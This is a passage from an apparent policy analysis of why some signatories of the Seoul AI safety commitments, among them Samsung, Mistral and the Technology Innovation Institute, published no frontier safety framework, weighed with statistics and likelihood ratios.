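Ten companies made both promises. The eight that later published frameworks averaged 67.5 percent on the White House commitments, while the two that did not, IBM and Inflection, scored 53.3 and 36.7 percent. A company's record on the first promise was only a rough guide to its record on the second, since IBM outscored Nvidia (50.0) and Cohere (43.4), which both published. The comparison is also slightly circular, because Wang and colleagues used safety frameworks as some of the evidence for their scores.

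The two designs treat a promise that does not apply to a company in opposite ways. In one, fourteen of the sixteen companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them only because they make no such models. If the Seoul count were as lenient, the five non-publishers without a large model would have kept their promise by having nothing to report. Only Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu would have failed, one American company and two others, and a gap that large would arise by chance 42 percent of the time. The case for a national difference therefore depends on the stricter rule, under which a small developer that publishes nothing has broken its promise. The British government also read the promise that way, but using the stricter rule is still a choice.

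### Developers that never signed

The tests so far cover only companies that signed the Seoul commitments, and some very capable developers did not. Of the twelve developers on Epoch's list of large models in mid-2025, nine had signed. The other three were ByteDance and Huawei in China and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. The Future of Life Institute grades two more developers that never signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and neither has a framework.

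Adding those two to the count would make the national difference look stronger, with nine of eleven American companies against three of eleven others (one-sided p = 0.015). It would also change the question from which companies kept a promise to which ones wrote frameworks. Chinese developers had their own domestic pledge, made in December 2024, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes as similar to the Seoul initiative.

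Selection probably hides part of the effect of capacity. A developer that knew it could not test for severe risks had a good reason not to sign. If many such developers stayed away, capacity was less of a problem for those that signed, and comparing them will make capacity look unimportant. Companies whose products plainly had nothing to do with severe risk also had a good reason not to sign, so the comparison may understate the effect of business models too. The twenty signatories can show why some companies broke this promise, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if every developer had to make it.

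### Weighing three cases

Details about a single company can distinguish between the explanations better than a count across all twenty signatories. A likelihood ratio can express how strongly those details favor one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 5 to 1 means that a reader should multiply the odds of the first explanation against the second by five.

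The probabilities in the next table are rough judgements of how likely a company's record would be if a given explanation were the main reason for its missing framework. The last column shows how confident a reader would be in each explanation after considering that record, having started with equal confidence in all three.

| Company | Capacity | Home government | Business model | Resulting confidence, in the same order |
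|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 10% | 10% | 50% | 14%, 14%, 71% |
| Mistral | 5% | 20% | 30% | 9%, 36%, 55% |
| Technology Innovation Institute | 20% | 30% | 40% | 22%, 33%, 44% |

Samsung's case should shift a reader's view the most. Its document covers the risks of its own phones and appliances, which is what one would expect from a company that thought severe risk was for others to address, and much less likely from one that lacked testers or official encouragement. The main reason for doubt is that Samsung now attributes the document to the less demanding Seoul AI Business Pledge. A reader who thinks this doubles the probability of such a document under the home-government explanation would still put the business-model explanation at about 63 percent.

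Mistral's record is strong evidence against a lack of capacity, because a framework as modest as Cohere's would have been enough. It is much less useful for choosing between the other two explanations, since it is consistent with Mistral's open-weight business and almost as consistent with France's silence. Mistral had large models, and Meta published a framework while releasing open ones, which both count against the business-model explanation. According to CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model*, Mistral also presents itself as a safer, European alternative to its rivals, which gives it a commercial reason to publish a safety framework.

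The table leaves out the possibility that Arthur Mensch does not believe in the risks a framework addresses, as his public remarks suggest. Such disbelief is separate from evaluation capacity and home government, and only partly a matter of business model. If it is added as a fourth explanation and judged to fit the record as well as the business model does, each ends up at 35 percent. But disbelief is not necessary for a company to go without a framework. Z.ai has none either, though according to the Future of Life Institute its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

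The Technology Innovation Institute is weak evidence for any of the three explanations, because it has given no reasons for not publishing a framework. Its small models favour the business-model explanation, though G42's models were also small and it did publish one. The apparent lack of any order from the state that runs the institute gives some support to the home-government explanation. The evaluation-capacity explanation is hard to check because nobody outside the institute knows whether it had staff who could test for severe risks. Knowing whether any official in Abu Dhabi asked for a framework would be more useful than all of this evidence. If one did and the institute still published nothing, the home-government explanation would be much weaker in this case.

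Multiplying the three rows together would give a result that is far too confident, making the business model ten times as likely as the home government and sixty times as likely as a lack of capacity. It would assume that the same explanation holds for all three companies, but Samsung may have written about the products it sells while Mistral may have relied on a friendly government. It would also treat the judgements as independent, but the same person made them all with the same biases, and three mistakes in the same direction would multiply too.
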